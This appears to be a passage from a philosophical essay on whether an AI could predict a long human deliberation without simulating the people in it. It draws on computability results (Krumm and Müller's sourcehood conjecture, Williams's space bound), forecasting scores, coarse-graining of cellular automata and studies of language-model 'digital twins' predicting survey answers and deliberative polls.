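Other researchers have found the same problem. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes a trivial Turing machine that counts as simulating a universal one if there are no limits on the functions that encode its input and decode its states. The paper concludes that such limits are essential. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) gives a similar example for cellular automata. Krumm and Müller's clock suggests that a limit on running time may not be enough.

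Their next machine creates the opposite difficulty. It simulates T step by step, as Hennie's does, but keeps T's work tape encrypted except for the cell T is currently using. Each cell has a key bit, and the machine encrypts the cell by flipping its symbol if the key bit is 1. Suppose four cells of T's tape read 1 0 0 1, their key bits are 0 1 1 1, and T is at the third cell. The machine stores 1 1 0 0. If T leaves the third cell unchanged and moves right, the machine encrypts that cell, decrypts the fourth and stores 1 1 1 1. It then erases the workings it used to find the key bits.

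Krumm and Müller choose a key whose bits each take exponentially long to compute (the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that such keys exist). The machine has to do this computation for only two cells per step. A read-out function that reports T's whole tape must decrypt nearly all of it at once, so it cannot reasonably be called simple. This argument is informal. It assumes that φ does not run T by itself, as it does with the clock, and that for some machines the only way to recover the tape is to break the encryption. This is not the only way for every T. If T just writes a row of ones, an observer can recover the tape by counting the cells in use, without decrypting any.

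Intuitively, the encrypting machine reproduces T's computation, since it applies T's rules to the correct symbols in the correct order. If T were John, the events that make up his thinking would occur in the machine, even though an outsider could not make sense of the tape. The clock contains no such events. An acceptable definition should therefore count the encrypting machine as a simulation and reject the clock. No limit on how hard the read-out function is to compute appears to do both.

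### Read-out functions that preserve structure

The last proposal in *Free agency and determinism* no longer requires φ to be easy to compute. Instead, φ must preserve structure, so similar states of T must correspond to similar states of U. More exactly, if φ maps a state C of the universal machine to the state c of T, then for any c′ close to c there must be a state C′ close to C that φ maps to c′. Hennie's machine meets this condition because changing one symbol on T's tape means changing a few symbols in the copy.

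A counting argument shows that the clock fails. Suppose T turns some 20-bit input into a billion bits of output. Flipping any one of those bits gives a state very close to the original, so the original has a billion close neighbours. An input and a number of ticks determine each clock state. If we measure the distance between two clock states as the difference in their ticks plus the differences between their inputs, a clock state within distance 5 of the original has an input of at most 25 bits and one of 11 possible tick counts. There are fewer than 740 million such states, so at least 260 million of the neighbours have no matching clock state within that distance. Krumm and Müller's general version uses a universal T, whose longest outputs grow faster than any computable function of the input's length, so the shortfall can be made as large as one likes.

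The encrypting machine does better under this proposal. Flipping one bit of T's tape flips one bit of the encrypted tape, so decryption preserves closeness even though it is very hard. But a different cipher could mix the whole tape, so that changing one bit of the original changed about half the bits of the encrypted version. A universal machine using that cipher would still go through T's steps, but it would fail the test if closeness meant differing in few bits. Krumm and Müller doubt that counting bits is the best measure. They suggest that closeness may have to mean some kind of functional similarity, possibly a different one for each machine, and that the definition may need more advanced mathematics such as category theory.

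The 2023 paper ends with a conjecture that leaves both closeness and the class of machines undefined. Krumm and Müller say they have not settled the conjecture, and nobody appears to have done so since.

### Williams's theorem and a machine with too little memory

A theorem from 2025 suggests a kind of universal machine that Krumm and Müller did not consider. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can be reproduced using memory proportional to √(t log t). The previous best bound, which John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved in the 1970s, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the new bound reduces the memory from about 25 billion cells to about 6 million. The theorem was later published in the *Journal of the ACM*, and Williams (2026), in *Some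 Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, announced extensions to other kinds of machine.

Williams divides the computation into periods of b steps and the tapes into blocks of b cells. What a block contains at the end of a period depends only on a few blocks from earlier periods, which in turn depend on a few others. These dependencies form a tree about t/b levels high, with the final result at its root. A program can recompute a branch each time it needs it to save memory, but the obvious way of doing this saves none, because it stores about b cells at every level, or about t cells in total.

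James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to use the same b cells at every level, even while they hold data that other parts of the calculation still need. A small example shows the principle. Suppose a program needs the product of 3 and 4, each the result of a branch, and the only two registers available already contain 10 and 20. It can add a branch's result to a register and later recompute the branch to subtract it again. It evaluates

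13 × 24 − 13 × 20 − 10 × 24 + 10 × 20 = 12

and leaves 10 and 20 in the registers at the end. Neither register ever contained just 3 or just 4. Computer scientists call this use of borrowed memory catalytic computation. *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026) defines it as computation with an extra tape that is already full, and that the machine may overwrite as long as it restores the original contents before it halts.

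Cook and Mertz's method does the same for arbitrary functions and needs only about log b more bits at each level. The total is about b + (t/b) log b, which is smallest when b is roughly √(t log t). Williams notes that the method guarantees only the value at the root, and that values elsewhere in the tree may become "scrambled".

Williams does not discuss sourcehood, and Krumm and Müller wrote before his theorem, so applying it to their conjecture is an inference. A universal machine W could work out T's output by Williams's method, one bit at a time, trying longer and longer running times until it finds one at which T has halted. If T takes a trillion steps and fills 100 billion cells, and W has only several million cells, W cannot write down even one of T's full states. A read-out function could still produce T's states from W's, but it would have to recompute most of what they contain,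 much as it does for the clock. W therefore looks like a universal machine that gets the right outputs without containing copies of the states that led to them. A version of this problem already existed when Krumm and Müller wrote, because their definition gives a machine a single work tape, and Williams mentions that Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman had a square-root method for machines with one read-write tape in 1968.

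A defender of the conjecture can reply that W does run T, in fragments. To evaluate a point in the tree, W must compute what T would do during a period of b steps, which it does by simulating those steps. But the registers contain mixtures rather than T's real data, and the method handles a mixture by combining the results of starting from every possible content of the relevant blocks. If T were John, the fragments of his actual morning would occur in W, along with fragments that began from every other arrangement of symbols, most of them meaningless. A program that ran every possible fragment, and wasn't designed to predict anyone, would contain his morning in the same sense. Containing his morning in this sense seems too weak a condition to make John the source of the prediction.

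W is also too slow for any AI to use for predicting people. Williams points out that the method needs a number of steps exponential in b to evaluate a single point, and b is in the millions in the example. Krumm and Müller can't easily use this as a defence, however, because they preferred sourcehood to irreducibility on the grounds that the time a simulation takes should not matter. They could limit the conjecture to universal machines that are not much slower than the original. The argument from the safe would then lose some of its generality, but the conjecture would be more plausible and would still cover any method an AI might use.

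The shortage of memory also depends on T using a lot of memory relative to its running time. If T fills only a million cells in its trillion steps, a full state fits easily into 6 million cells. A thousand years of argument may be closer to this case, because it takes place in the same 1,000 brains. A single block would then be large enough for a full state, and the fragments that W runs would be long stretches of the whole process.

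Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, explains that Williams's argument does not carry over to machines that toss coins, because every recomputation would have to use the same tosses. He uses another method to prove a weaker space bound of t/√(log t), which saves a factor of about six for a trillion steps. His method counts exactly how many sequences of tosses lead to a yes, so it gives the exact odds of each answer without following any one history from beginning to end. Krumm and Müller avoid the issue by assuming that John is deterministic.

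All this counts against the intuition behind the conjecture, though it can't refute the conjecture itself, because the central terms haven't been defined yet. Apart from rare exceptions, Krumm and Müller find it extremely hard to imagine a universal machine that doesn't work step by step. Williams's method works in another way for every machine with a fixed number of tapes. It surprised specialists, many of whom had believed for decades that nothing like it was possible.

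### What a proof would add to the joining argument

The argument from prediction to authority has a gap, because a simulation might get the verdict right without containing anyone who thinks. A premise like sourcehood could close that gap. If sourcehood held for these people, every exact prediction of their verdict would contain a copy of the states they would have gone through while arguing. A functionalist would then have to accept that deliberation took place inside the AI, whatever method its builders thought they were using and even if it took ten times as long as the real debate would have.

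Even if the conjecture were proved, the AI might still be able to predict people without copying them. The conjecture concerns exact outputs, so it doesn't limit forecasts that are only 90% accurate. It also covers only most inputs, and the AI's one input, a set of scans and a question about the stars, could be an exception. Krumm and Müller noted in the first version of the paper that the exceptions might vary from one universal machine to another, so John might count as a source for many machines but not all. An AI that is free to choose its method needs only one machine that can predict the 1,000 people without copying them.

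Nobody has shown that human beings belong to the relevant class. Krumm and Müller deliberately leave psychology and neuroscience out of their analysis. Their reason for applying it to people is the general point that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain. People who argue for 1,000 years will presumably forget things and repeat themselves a great deal. A predictor might skip much of that without affecting the result, as the modified universal machine skips the useless prime number.

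The argument also depends on which machine T is. John can be described atom by atom or neuron by neuron, and if both descriptions are accurate enough, they predict the same breakfast. A universal machine that receives the atomic description could switch to the neural one and get the right output without copying the atoms, so the atomic machine is outside the class. The neural machine is excluded too if some still coarser description always predicts the right breakfast. Sourcehood can therefore hold, at most, for the coarsest process that always yields the same outputs. If that process is detailed enough to be John thinking about his wife, a proof would give the joining argument the premise it needs. But for the 1,000 people, the process might be a few hundred opinions and a rule for how they spread, and an exact prediction could then copy it perfectly without containing a person.

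## The argument that a decision can be predicted without being rerun

Krumm and Müller's conjecture covers exact predictions, but the AI with the thousand scans might not need an exact one. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues that computational irreducibility rules out prediction only if a prediction must cover every case, look ahead without limit, or get every detail right. On his account, no successful prediction in science meets those standards, so a process can be irreducible and still be predictable in the ordinary sense.

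Tabatabaei Ghomi disagrees with philosophers such as Mark Bedau, who defines a kind of emergent phenomenon as one that nobody can derive except by simulation, and who relies on irreducibility to guarantee this. Irreducibility might stop anyone from working out the position of a pinball in every possible game, after any length of time and to unlimited precision, but it would not stop a pinball genius from predicting it very well. Bedau later limited the claim to accurate and complete derivations. Tabatabaei Ghomi answers that every physical system is emergent by that standard, including the ones physicists predict best.

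### Counting bacteria

Suppose a population starts with one bacterium, every bacterium divides in two each generation, and none dies. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares several programs for counting the bacteria after n generations.

- Program A adds one for every bacterium present, generation by generation. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 additions.
- Program B doubles the total once per generation, which takes n doublings.
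- Program C calculates 2^n by repeated squaring, in a number of steps roughly proportional to log n.

To find the population after 20 generations, A makes 1,048,575 additions, B makes 20 doublings and C makes 5 multiplications. Only C skips generations. B calculates the population in every generation, but it is still a shortcut for A because it doesn't deal with the bacteria one at a time. An AI might similarly forecast a debate year by year without simulating each of the 1,000 people.

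A fourth program, B′, uses the same approach as B but performs more operations. Computer scientists usually rank programs by how fast the work grows with n, so B and B′ rank equally. B still finishes first, so it can predict B′. Even A, whose work grows far faster, finishes before B′ for up to about ten generations. Definitions of irreducibility that compare growth rates, as Zwirn and Delahaye's does, therefore don't rule out faster prediction over a particular finite period, such as 1,000 years.

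But B beats B′ only by leaving out unnecessary work, and it still produces every generation's population in order. An AI that beat the 1,000 people in this way would still be running their deliberation, just without the unnecessary steps. To predict their decision without running their reasoning, it would have to work like C, or leave out individual thinkers as B leaves out individual bacteria.

Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates his point about precision with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits each town once and returns to the start. He repeats an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10^62 centuries to solve it for 100 towns. That must be the time needed to try every route, because better programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. Finding a route slightly longer than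 the shortest takes much less time. An amoeba can find approximate solutions to problems of this kind in a time that grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

### Scoring a forecast

If predictions can be better or worse, the AI's builders need a way to grade them. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for weather forecasts:

B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

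Here n is the number of forecasts and pᵢⱼ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome j on occasion i. Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. He imagines four forecasters over ten rainy days.

| Forecaster | Days right | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious | 6 | 60% | 0.48 |
| Bold | 6 | 90% | 0.66 |
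| Demon | 0 | 100% | 2 |

Cautious and Bold make the same calls. When they are right, Bold adds (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 to her total and Cautious adds 0.32. When they are wrong, Bold adds 1.62 and Cautious adds 0.72. Bold does worse than a forecaster who gives rain and sun 50% each every day, and so scores 0.5, even though Bold is right more often than not.

The AI's 90% forecast that people would leave the stars alone deserves trust only if forecasts like it come true about nine times in ten, which would give an average Brier score of 0.18. Checking this would require comparing many such forecasts with what happened, but nobody has observed even one 1,000-year argument among 1,000 people. The Brier score also doesn't account for the stakes. It penalises both kinds of wrong forecast equally, even though people can still settle the nearer stars later if they wrongly leave them alone,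 but may be unable to withdraw if they wrongly settle them.

### What coarse-graining keeps

The best evidence that an irreducible process can have predictable large-scale behavior comes from cellular automata. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld used a three-step method to try to coarse-grain all 256 of the simplest rules, the family that includes Rule 110.

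1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection, which replaces each block with a single coarse cell.
3. Check whether the coarse cells follow a rule of their own. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then projecting must give the same result as projecting first and then running the coarse rule for one step.

They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, and suspect that they failed with the other 16 only for lack of computing power.

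Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random, is one example. If its cells are grouped in threes, and a coarse cell is 1 only when all three of its cells are 1, the coarse row follows Rule 128. Under that rule, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 before, so a solid run of 1s loses one coarse cell from each end at every coarse step, which is three original steps. If a row's only all-1 triplets form an unbroken run of 100, we can therefore predict that exactly 60 will remain after 60 original steps, without computing the rows in between.

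Israeli and Goldenfeld also coarse-grained Rule 110, which they count as irreducible because it is universal (a looser test than Zwirn and Delahaye's). They used blocks of five cells, replacing the block 01010 with a 1 and every other block with a 0. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so after one step the coarse row is all 0s and stays that way. This prediction is always correct, but we learn nothing of interest from it about the original row, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call the result trivial. An AI could forecast with equal confidence that the 1,000 people will not all spend their last year studying prime numbers, but we would learn almost nothing about what each of them will choose.

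Some of their other examples keep more information. They coarse-grained one version of a universal automaton with 14 cell values into a rule with four values, under which cells never change. The new rule preserves three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the rest. In a shorter paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they describe an automaton whose cells each hold a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. Anyone interested only in the digits can ignore the letters, since they never affect the digits. The AI could drop the 1,000 people's small talk for the same reason, provided the small talk never turns allies into enemies.

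Detail can also be safe to drop even when it has large effects. Israeli and Goldenfeld give the example of a chaotic system that ends up circling in one of two regions. A tiny disturbance changes its path completely, but a coarse description can still record which region it is in. A chance remark might likewise change every later conversation among the 1,000 people without changing the verdict.

Israeli and Goldenfeld were free to keep any projection that worked, but the AI's coarse description has to preserve the verdict. Even a one-bit verdict, such as "leave" or "settle", can be hard to preserve. From most random starting rows, Rule 110 gradually settles into a background that repeats every 14 cells, with eight 1s in each repeat, so we can predict that most cells in a distant row will be 1s. Whether the number of 1s is odd is also a one-bit question, but changing any single cell reverses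 the answer, and nobody knows a general way to find it without computing the row. The 1,000 people's verdict is like the majority of cells if they would split 900 to 100 however the debate went, but more like the odd-or-even question if it depends on whether somebody thinks of a certain argument in year 412.

### Solving the problem the people would solve

Someone can predict that a calculator will display 1,776 for 37 × 48 by doing the multiplication, without knowing anything about the calculator's circuits. This works only if the calculator gives the correct answer. Many cheap calculators carry out operations in the order the user types them, so they display 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 instead of 14. Predicting the 20 requires knowing something about how the calculator works.

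An AI can predict people in the same way when they are likely to find the correct answer. But a better problem-solver is not always better at predicting people. Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005) discusses simple statistical rules that typically predict more reliably than human experts on a wide variety of problems. An AI that used such a rule would often predict the outcome correctly, but it would mispredict the experts' judgments when the experts were wrong.

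For questions of value, the method needs a correct answer that the AI can find without asking what the people would conclude. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, the AI could look for them directly and predict that the 1,000 people would find them too. The method doesn't work if the right answer is whatever the people would conclude, as it is for Christiano's H, because the AI then has no separate problem to solve. It is most useful for the factual parts of a deliberation. Fred's choice of box B follows from where the diamond is and the fact that he wants it, and some of the argument about the stars will also depend on facts, such as whether settlers there could live well.

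### Convergence

If someone sets a calculator to radians, types any number and keeps pressing the cosine key, the display approaches 0.739. Anyone who knows this can predict the display after 100 presses without knowing the starting number or any of the numbers in between. If a deliberation converged in the same way, anyone who knew its end point could easily predict the decision without rerunning the steps.

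The AI could look for the end point by running many crude models of the debate, varying the opening speakers and the order of arguments. If they all ended with "leave", that would be evidence that the real debate would too, though the models might all end there only because they shared a flaw. The AI could also check whether societies that had little contact with one another reached the same view.

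People disagree about whether human values converge under long reflection. A commenter in *CEV*, a forum thread on coherent extrapolated volition, thinks agreement gets harder the further one extrapolates, because people's ideals differ more than the choices they make under practical constraints. The commenter would first work out what humanity wants jointly and then extrapolate. The outcome of reflection can also depend on the path it takes, as when someone adopts a principle early and then judges every later argument by it.

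People with very different starting points already condemn cruelty for its own sake, so it seems reasonable to predict that the 1,000 people would too. Convergence is a weaker basis for predicting whether they would settle the stars, because that depends partly on whether it is good to create additional happy people, which philosophers have debated for decades without agreeing. Even where views converge, the cause may be a bias that everyone shares, so a predictable verdict may still be unwise.

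### Stored answers

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent to people who talk to it but only looks up each reply in a table of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. The full table would be too large to build. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 strings of ten words, and 10^300 sequences of ten such strings. Even if only a tiny fraction of these sequences made sense, they would far outnumber the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

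The AI's table could have a single entry, like the program that prints "leave", but someone has to fill it in. If the builders ran the emulations last year and wrote down the verdict, the look-up is fast only because the deliberation has already taken place. If they solved the moral problem themselves, or relied on convergence, the table records a prediction they made that way. If they tossed a coin, the entry may be correct, but the AI has no reason to trust it. A table therefore lets the AI answer without deliberation at that moment, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found the answer without deliberation.

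Laws, court judgments and records of old debates give humanity a partial table of answers to questions of value. An AI can look up what people concluded about similar cases and adjust for the differences. This should work best for questions that many people have already thought through. Records of deliberation are scarcer than records of quick reactions. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) contrasted the clicks and likes behind video recommendations with tasks that take deliberation, such as hiring and trial verdicts, on which machine learning had made little progress at the time. There are also no records of what anyone concluded after 1,000 years of deliberation.

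### Whether language models retrace human thinking

Language models learn by predicting the next word of text, most of which people wrote. Researchers have argued on alignment forums about whether the models make these predictions by imitating how people think.

Some stress that predicting a person is a different task from being that person, and often a harder one. A web page might list the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a predictor that sees the product first has to factor it. People also make mistakes without trying, and a predictor has to work out which mistakes they will make. A model that became good enough at such prediction could play a person as an actor does, without thinking like that person.

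Others reply that this describes an ideal predictor, and that real models have limited computing power. When somebody makes a systematic error, going through the same faulty steps may be the way to predict it that takes the least computation. One participant suggested asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the model does better the second way, some of its ability comes from copying human reasoning. The answer may vary with the model and the subject.

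The test for the AI would compare the odds of "leave" it states immediately with the odds it states after writing out a debate among the 1,000 people. The written debate simulates only what people say to one another, not their brains. If it produced better forecasts, that would suggest that the AI can predict the decision without emulating brains, but not without going through the arguments. If the immediate answer were just as good, the arguments might be unnecessary too, unless the model was going through them internally.

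### Noise

An emulation may not give an exact prediction either. Yudkowsky mentions someone with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and gives three possible reasons for the uncertainty: quantum randomness, unknown facts, and calculations too long to carry out. A better scan could supply missing facts and a faster computer could finish more of the calculations, but neither would remove quantum randomness.

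If tiny random disturbances in the 1,000 brains can grow until they change the verdict, the scans determine only the odds, such as 60% for leaving the stars alone and 40% for settling them. The builders then have to feed random numbers to the emulations, and the verdict depends on which numbers they use. A single run samples one of the deliberations that the people might have had.

One run makes a poor forecast by the Brier score, where lower is better. If p is the probability of "leave", a forecaster who states the true odds scores 2p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.48 when p is 60%. An AI that runs the emulations once and reports the result as certain will be wrong whenever the living people's own debate would have gone the other way. That happens with probability 2p(1 − p), and each miss adds 2 points, so the average score is 4p(1 − p), or 0.96. This is twice as bad as stating the true odds,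 and much worse than the 0.5 scored by someone who knows nothing and gives even odds.

The AI can do better by running the emulations several times and reporting how often each verdict comes up. With m runs the average score is 2p(1 − p)(1 + 1/m), so ten runs get within 10% of the best possible score. But each run contains a million person-years of experience, so ten contain ten million. A forecasting model that used less computation but estimated the odds well would score better than a single perfect emulation.

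Noise matters less if deliberation converges, because it may change every conversation and still leave the verdict the same. Nobody can yet test this by emulating the same people twice. If the verdict is sensitive to noise, the AI should predict a distribution over verdicts, and it then has to decide what to do with that distribution. When a forecast is too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

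However, the living people would also deliberate only once, and chance would affect their decision too. Courts don't set aside a jury's verdict just because another jury might have decided differently. So if emulated people have the authority to decide, one emulated run could produce a valid decision even if it poorly predicts what the living people would decide.

### What would make an approximate prediction valid

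In a forum discussion of indirect normativity, one researcher doubted that an AI could feasibly predict a very long deliberation exactly. The researcher added that it is hard to define a valid approximate prediction without first specifying the AI's goal in some other way.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's U to a count of prime numbers. An estimate of that count can be off by 1% and still be useful, but verdicts have no such obvious scale of error. Suppose the 1,000 people would leave every star system alone, and the AI predicts that they would settle one in 100. The prediction is right about 99% of the systems. If the people believed that nobody may touch the stars, the prediction is completely wrong, but if they just wanted to keep most of the sky wild, it is nearly right. The AI therefore can't measure its error without knowing the values it is trying to predict.

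Another participant replied that the AI can treat U as unknown and choose the action with the highest expected value, as in Arbital's rule, without approximating the verdict. The people's valuations then determine how much each possible mistake matters. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they would rate settling the stars at 0.6 and leaving them alone at 0.5, and a 40% chance that they would rate settling at 0 and leaving at 0.9. Settling has an expected value of 0.36 and leaving has 0.66, so the AI leaves the stars alone, even though the people would probably have slightly preferred to settle them.

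This avoids having to say how close two verdicts are, but it relies on the AI's probabilities being good. The researcher who raised the objection hoped to use a mathematical standard, under which an estimate is good enough if no efficient program could do better on average over a suitable class of problems. The other participant answered that such guarantees apply only in the limit, and mean little in practice unless the AI can train on examples as complex as the real case. He suggested a looser standard, under which it might be enough for an AI to sincerely try its best, as a person can, to do what some immensely long reflection would recommend, as long as it was very good at short-term tasks such as gathering resources. That is reasonable for an AI that can keep its options open, but it gives less guidance on how sure the AI must be before it does something irreversible to the stars.

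The builders can at least test the AI on shorter deliberations by asking it what a group of people will conclude after a day, a month or a year of argument, letting the group argue, and scoring the forecasts. Good scores would support the AI's methods for debates of those lengths. But an error too small to notice after a year could determine the verdict after a thousand years, and no group of people can argue long enough to reveal it.

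## How well AI models predict people who deliberate

Of the methods researchers have tested, the digital twin comes closest to a forecast of the 1,000 people. A digital twin is a model fitted to data about one person to answer as that person would. It does not copy the brain, and today it is usually a language model with notes about the person in its prompt. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. In the study's first version, the twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives a figure of about 70% for twins given only a person's demographics. Later tests were less encouraging. Peng, Gui and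 colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, using twins given each person's answers to over 500 questions. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect and random answers get 0.629, but a model given only demographics scored 0.746. The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people's answers.

These tests, like those of programs that predict patients' treatment preferences, mostly cover answers that people can give on the spot. The AI with the thousand scans has to predict something harder, the result of a long collective deliberation. Unless the debate would end in the same place whatever anyone said, it also has to predict how people's answers change after they hear arguments. Someone can know what a friend thinks about nuclear power without knowing which argument would change her mind.

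### Fixed opinions

Park and colleagues have since repeated their predictions with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, leaving out 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. They now report how often each method picked the person's actual answer.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
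| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees, without a language model | 72.6% |
| Twin with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller language model, trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's demographics were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and the person's other survey answers closed about two-thirds of the remaining gap between the predictions' accuracy and people's consistency in their own answers.

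Decision trees are programs that sort people by a series of simple tests, here on their demographics and their answers to other questions. They predicted people's answers as well as the best twin that had no extra training. The trees had some advantage, because they learned from other participants' answers to the question they had to predict. Still, the result shows that a program can predict many fixed opinions without reproducing the thinking behind them.

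The twins seem to find some answers in the interview and infer others. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The twins were worse at predicting what people did with real money at stake. In five economic games, the best-informed twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people missed their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues also ran five experiments in which random groups saw different versions of a scenario. The twins reproduced which effects were large and which were small, but typically made them about five times too big. This is a warning about shifts, since those experiments measured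 how people respond to something new. (Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations.)

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from a website where 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates. Language models trained on the choices of half the people predicted the choices of the other half from their demographics and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually beat the rule that people always prefer their own side's proposals, and they also did fairly well when both proposals came from the same candidate, where that rule gives no answer.

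The study's models are old because the thesis reprints a 2024 paper. The main test held out people rather than proposals, although the thesis presents the work as predicting citizens' views of proposals they have not yet considered. The models had already learned what other participants thought of the same policies. An AI forecasting a debate about the stars would have no record of what others decided.

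The Brazilian data suggest how an AI could generalize from 1,000 scanned people to everyone else. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised this to roughly 75%. But the models predicted left-wing and college-educated participants better than others, so a sample extended this way could misrepresent the rest.

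### Shifts after balanced information

The best data on how people change their minds come from deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a representative group, give its members balanced material and time to discuss it, and survey them again. They want to learn what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly, which is a modest version of the question the AI has to answer. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that average opinion often changes substantially in these polls.

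Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used America in One Room, a 2019 poll that brought together 526 registered voters. They gave language models a description of each voter, covering party, age, income and ten other attributes, and asked the models survey questions before and after showing them a balanced briefing. They tested GPT-5.1 on all 72 questions and four other models on 20, using only 100 of the voters for three of those four models.

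The differences were clearest on five questions about supporters of the opposing party, such as whether "those people" know enough. Answers were on a 0-to-10 scale, where a positive shift means more hostility.

| | Average shift | Distance from the human shift |
|---|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
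| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

Real voters became slightly less hostile after deliberating, while GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. GPT-5.1 got the direction of change wrong on four of the five questions about the other party, but on only 12 of the 47 questions about policy. Three other models got the direction of the change in hostility right but predicted a change five to seven times too large. A prediction of no change would have been off by 0.21, a smaller error than any of the five models made.

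Wali and Tayyab think that the models follow a stereotype of the person instead of reasoning from the briefing. To test this, they replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta. The voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini then both shifted by −0.75, becoming friendlier to their opponents by more than three times as much as the real voters did after deliberating about politics. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. The result also suggests the simpler problem that any text placed before the question can change the answer.

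The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage because they only received a briefing, while the real voters also discussed the issues in small groups and questioned competing experts.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) avoided this mismatch in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* by giving each twin what one particular person had seen. In the original experiment, people rated from 0 to 4 how much they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel. They then saw other participants' ratings and reasons and could change their own. The comparison covers 341 people over three rounds (1,023 cases) and 12 openly available models. The only personal information the twins received was each person's demographics and the results of a short personality test.

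The best correlation between people's first ratings and their twins' was 0.31, and the correlations between their changes in rating were weak. The twins generally changed their ratings more than the people did. Proma and colleagues also correlated these changes with the gap between a participant's first rating and the average rating they saw. This correlation was about 0.32 for people, but higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55. Larger models were not reliably better.

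Models that reason step by step had particular difficulty predicting people's first ratings. Their predictions averaged 1.45, while people's ratings averaged 2.25. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at recognising that. If so, they mistakenly based their predictions on whether the statements were true instead of on how people would rate them.

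### A three-day deliberation in South Korea

In 2017 the South Korean government was unsure whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A panel of 471 citizens studied the question, met for three days and recommended resuming construction. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce what happened. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to testing a forecast of a collective deliberation.

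Jang and colleagues built 498 agents, each a language model playing one respondent to the poll's first survey. They chose respondents who matched the panel in sex, age and initial opinion. They gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the initial opinion. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds. In a separate run, each agent argued alone, without seeing what the others wrote.

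The table gives the share who favoured resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before | After reading | After debate | After arguing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
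| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

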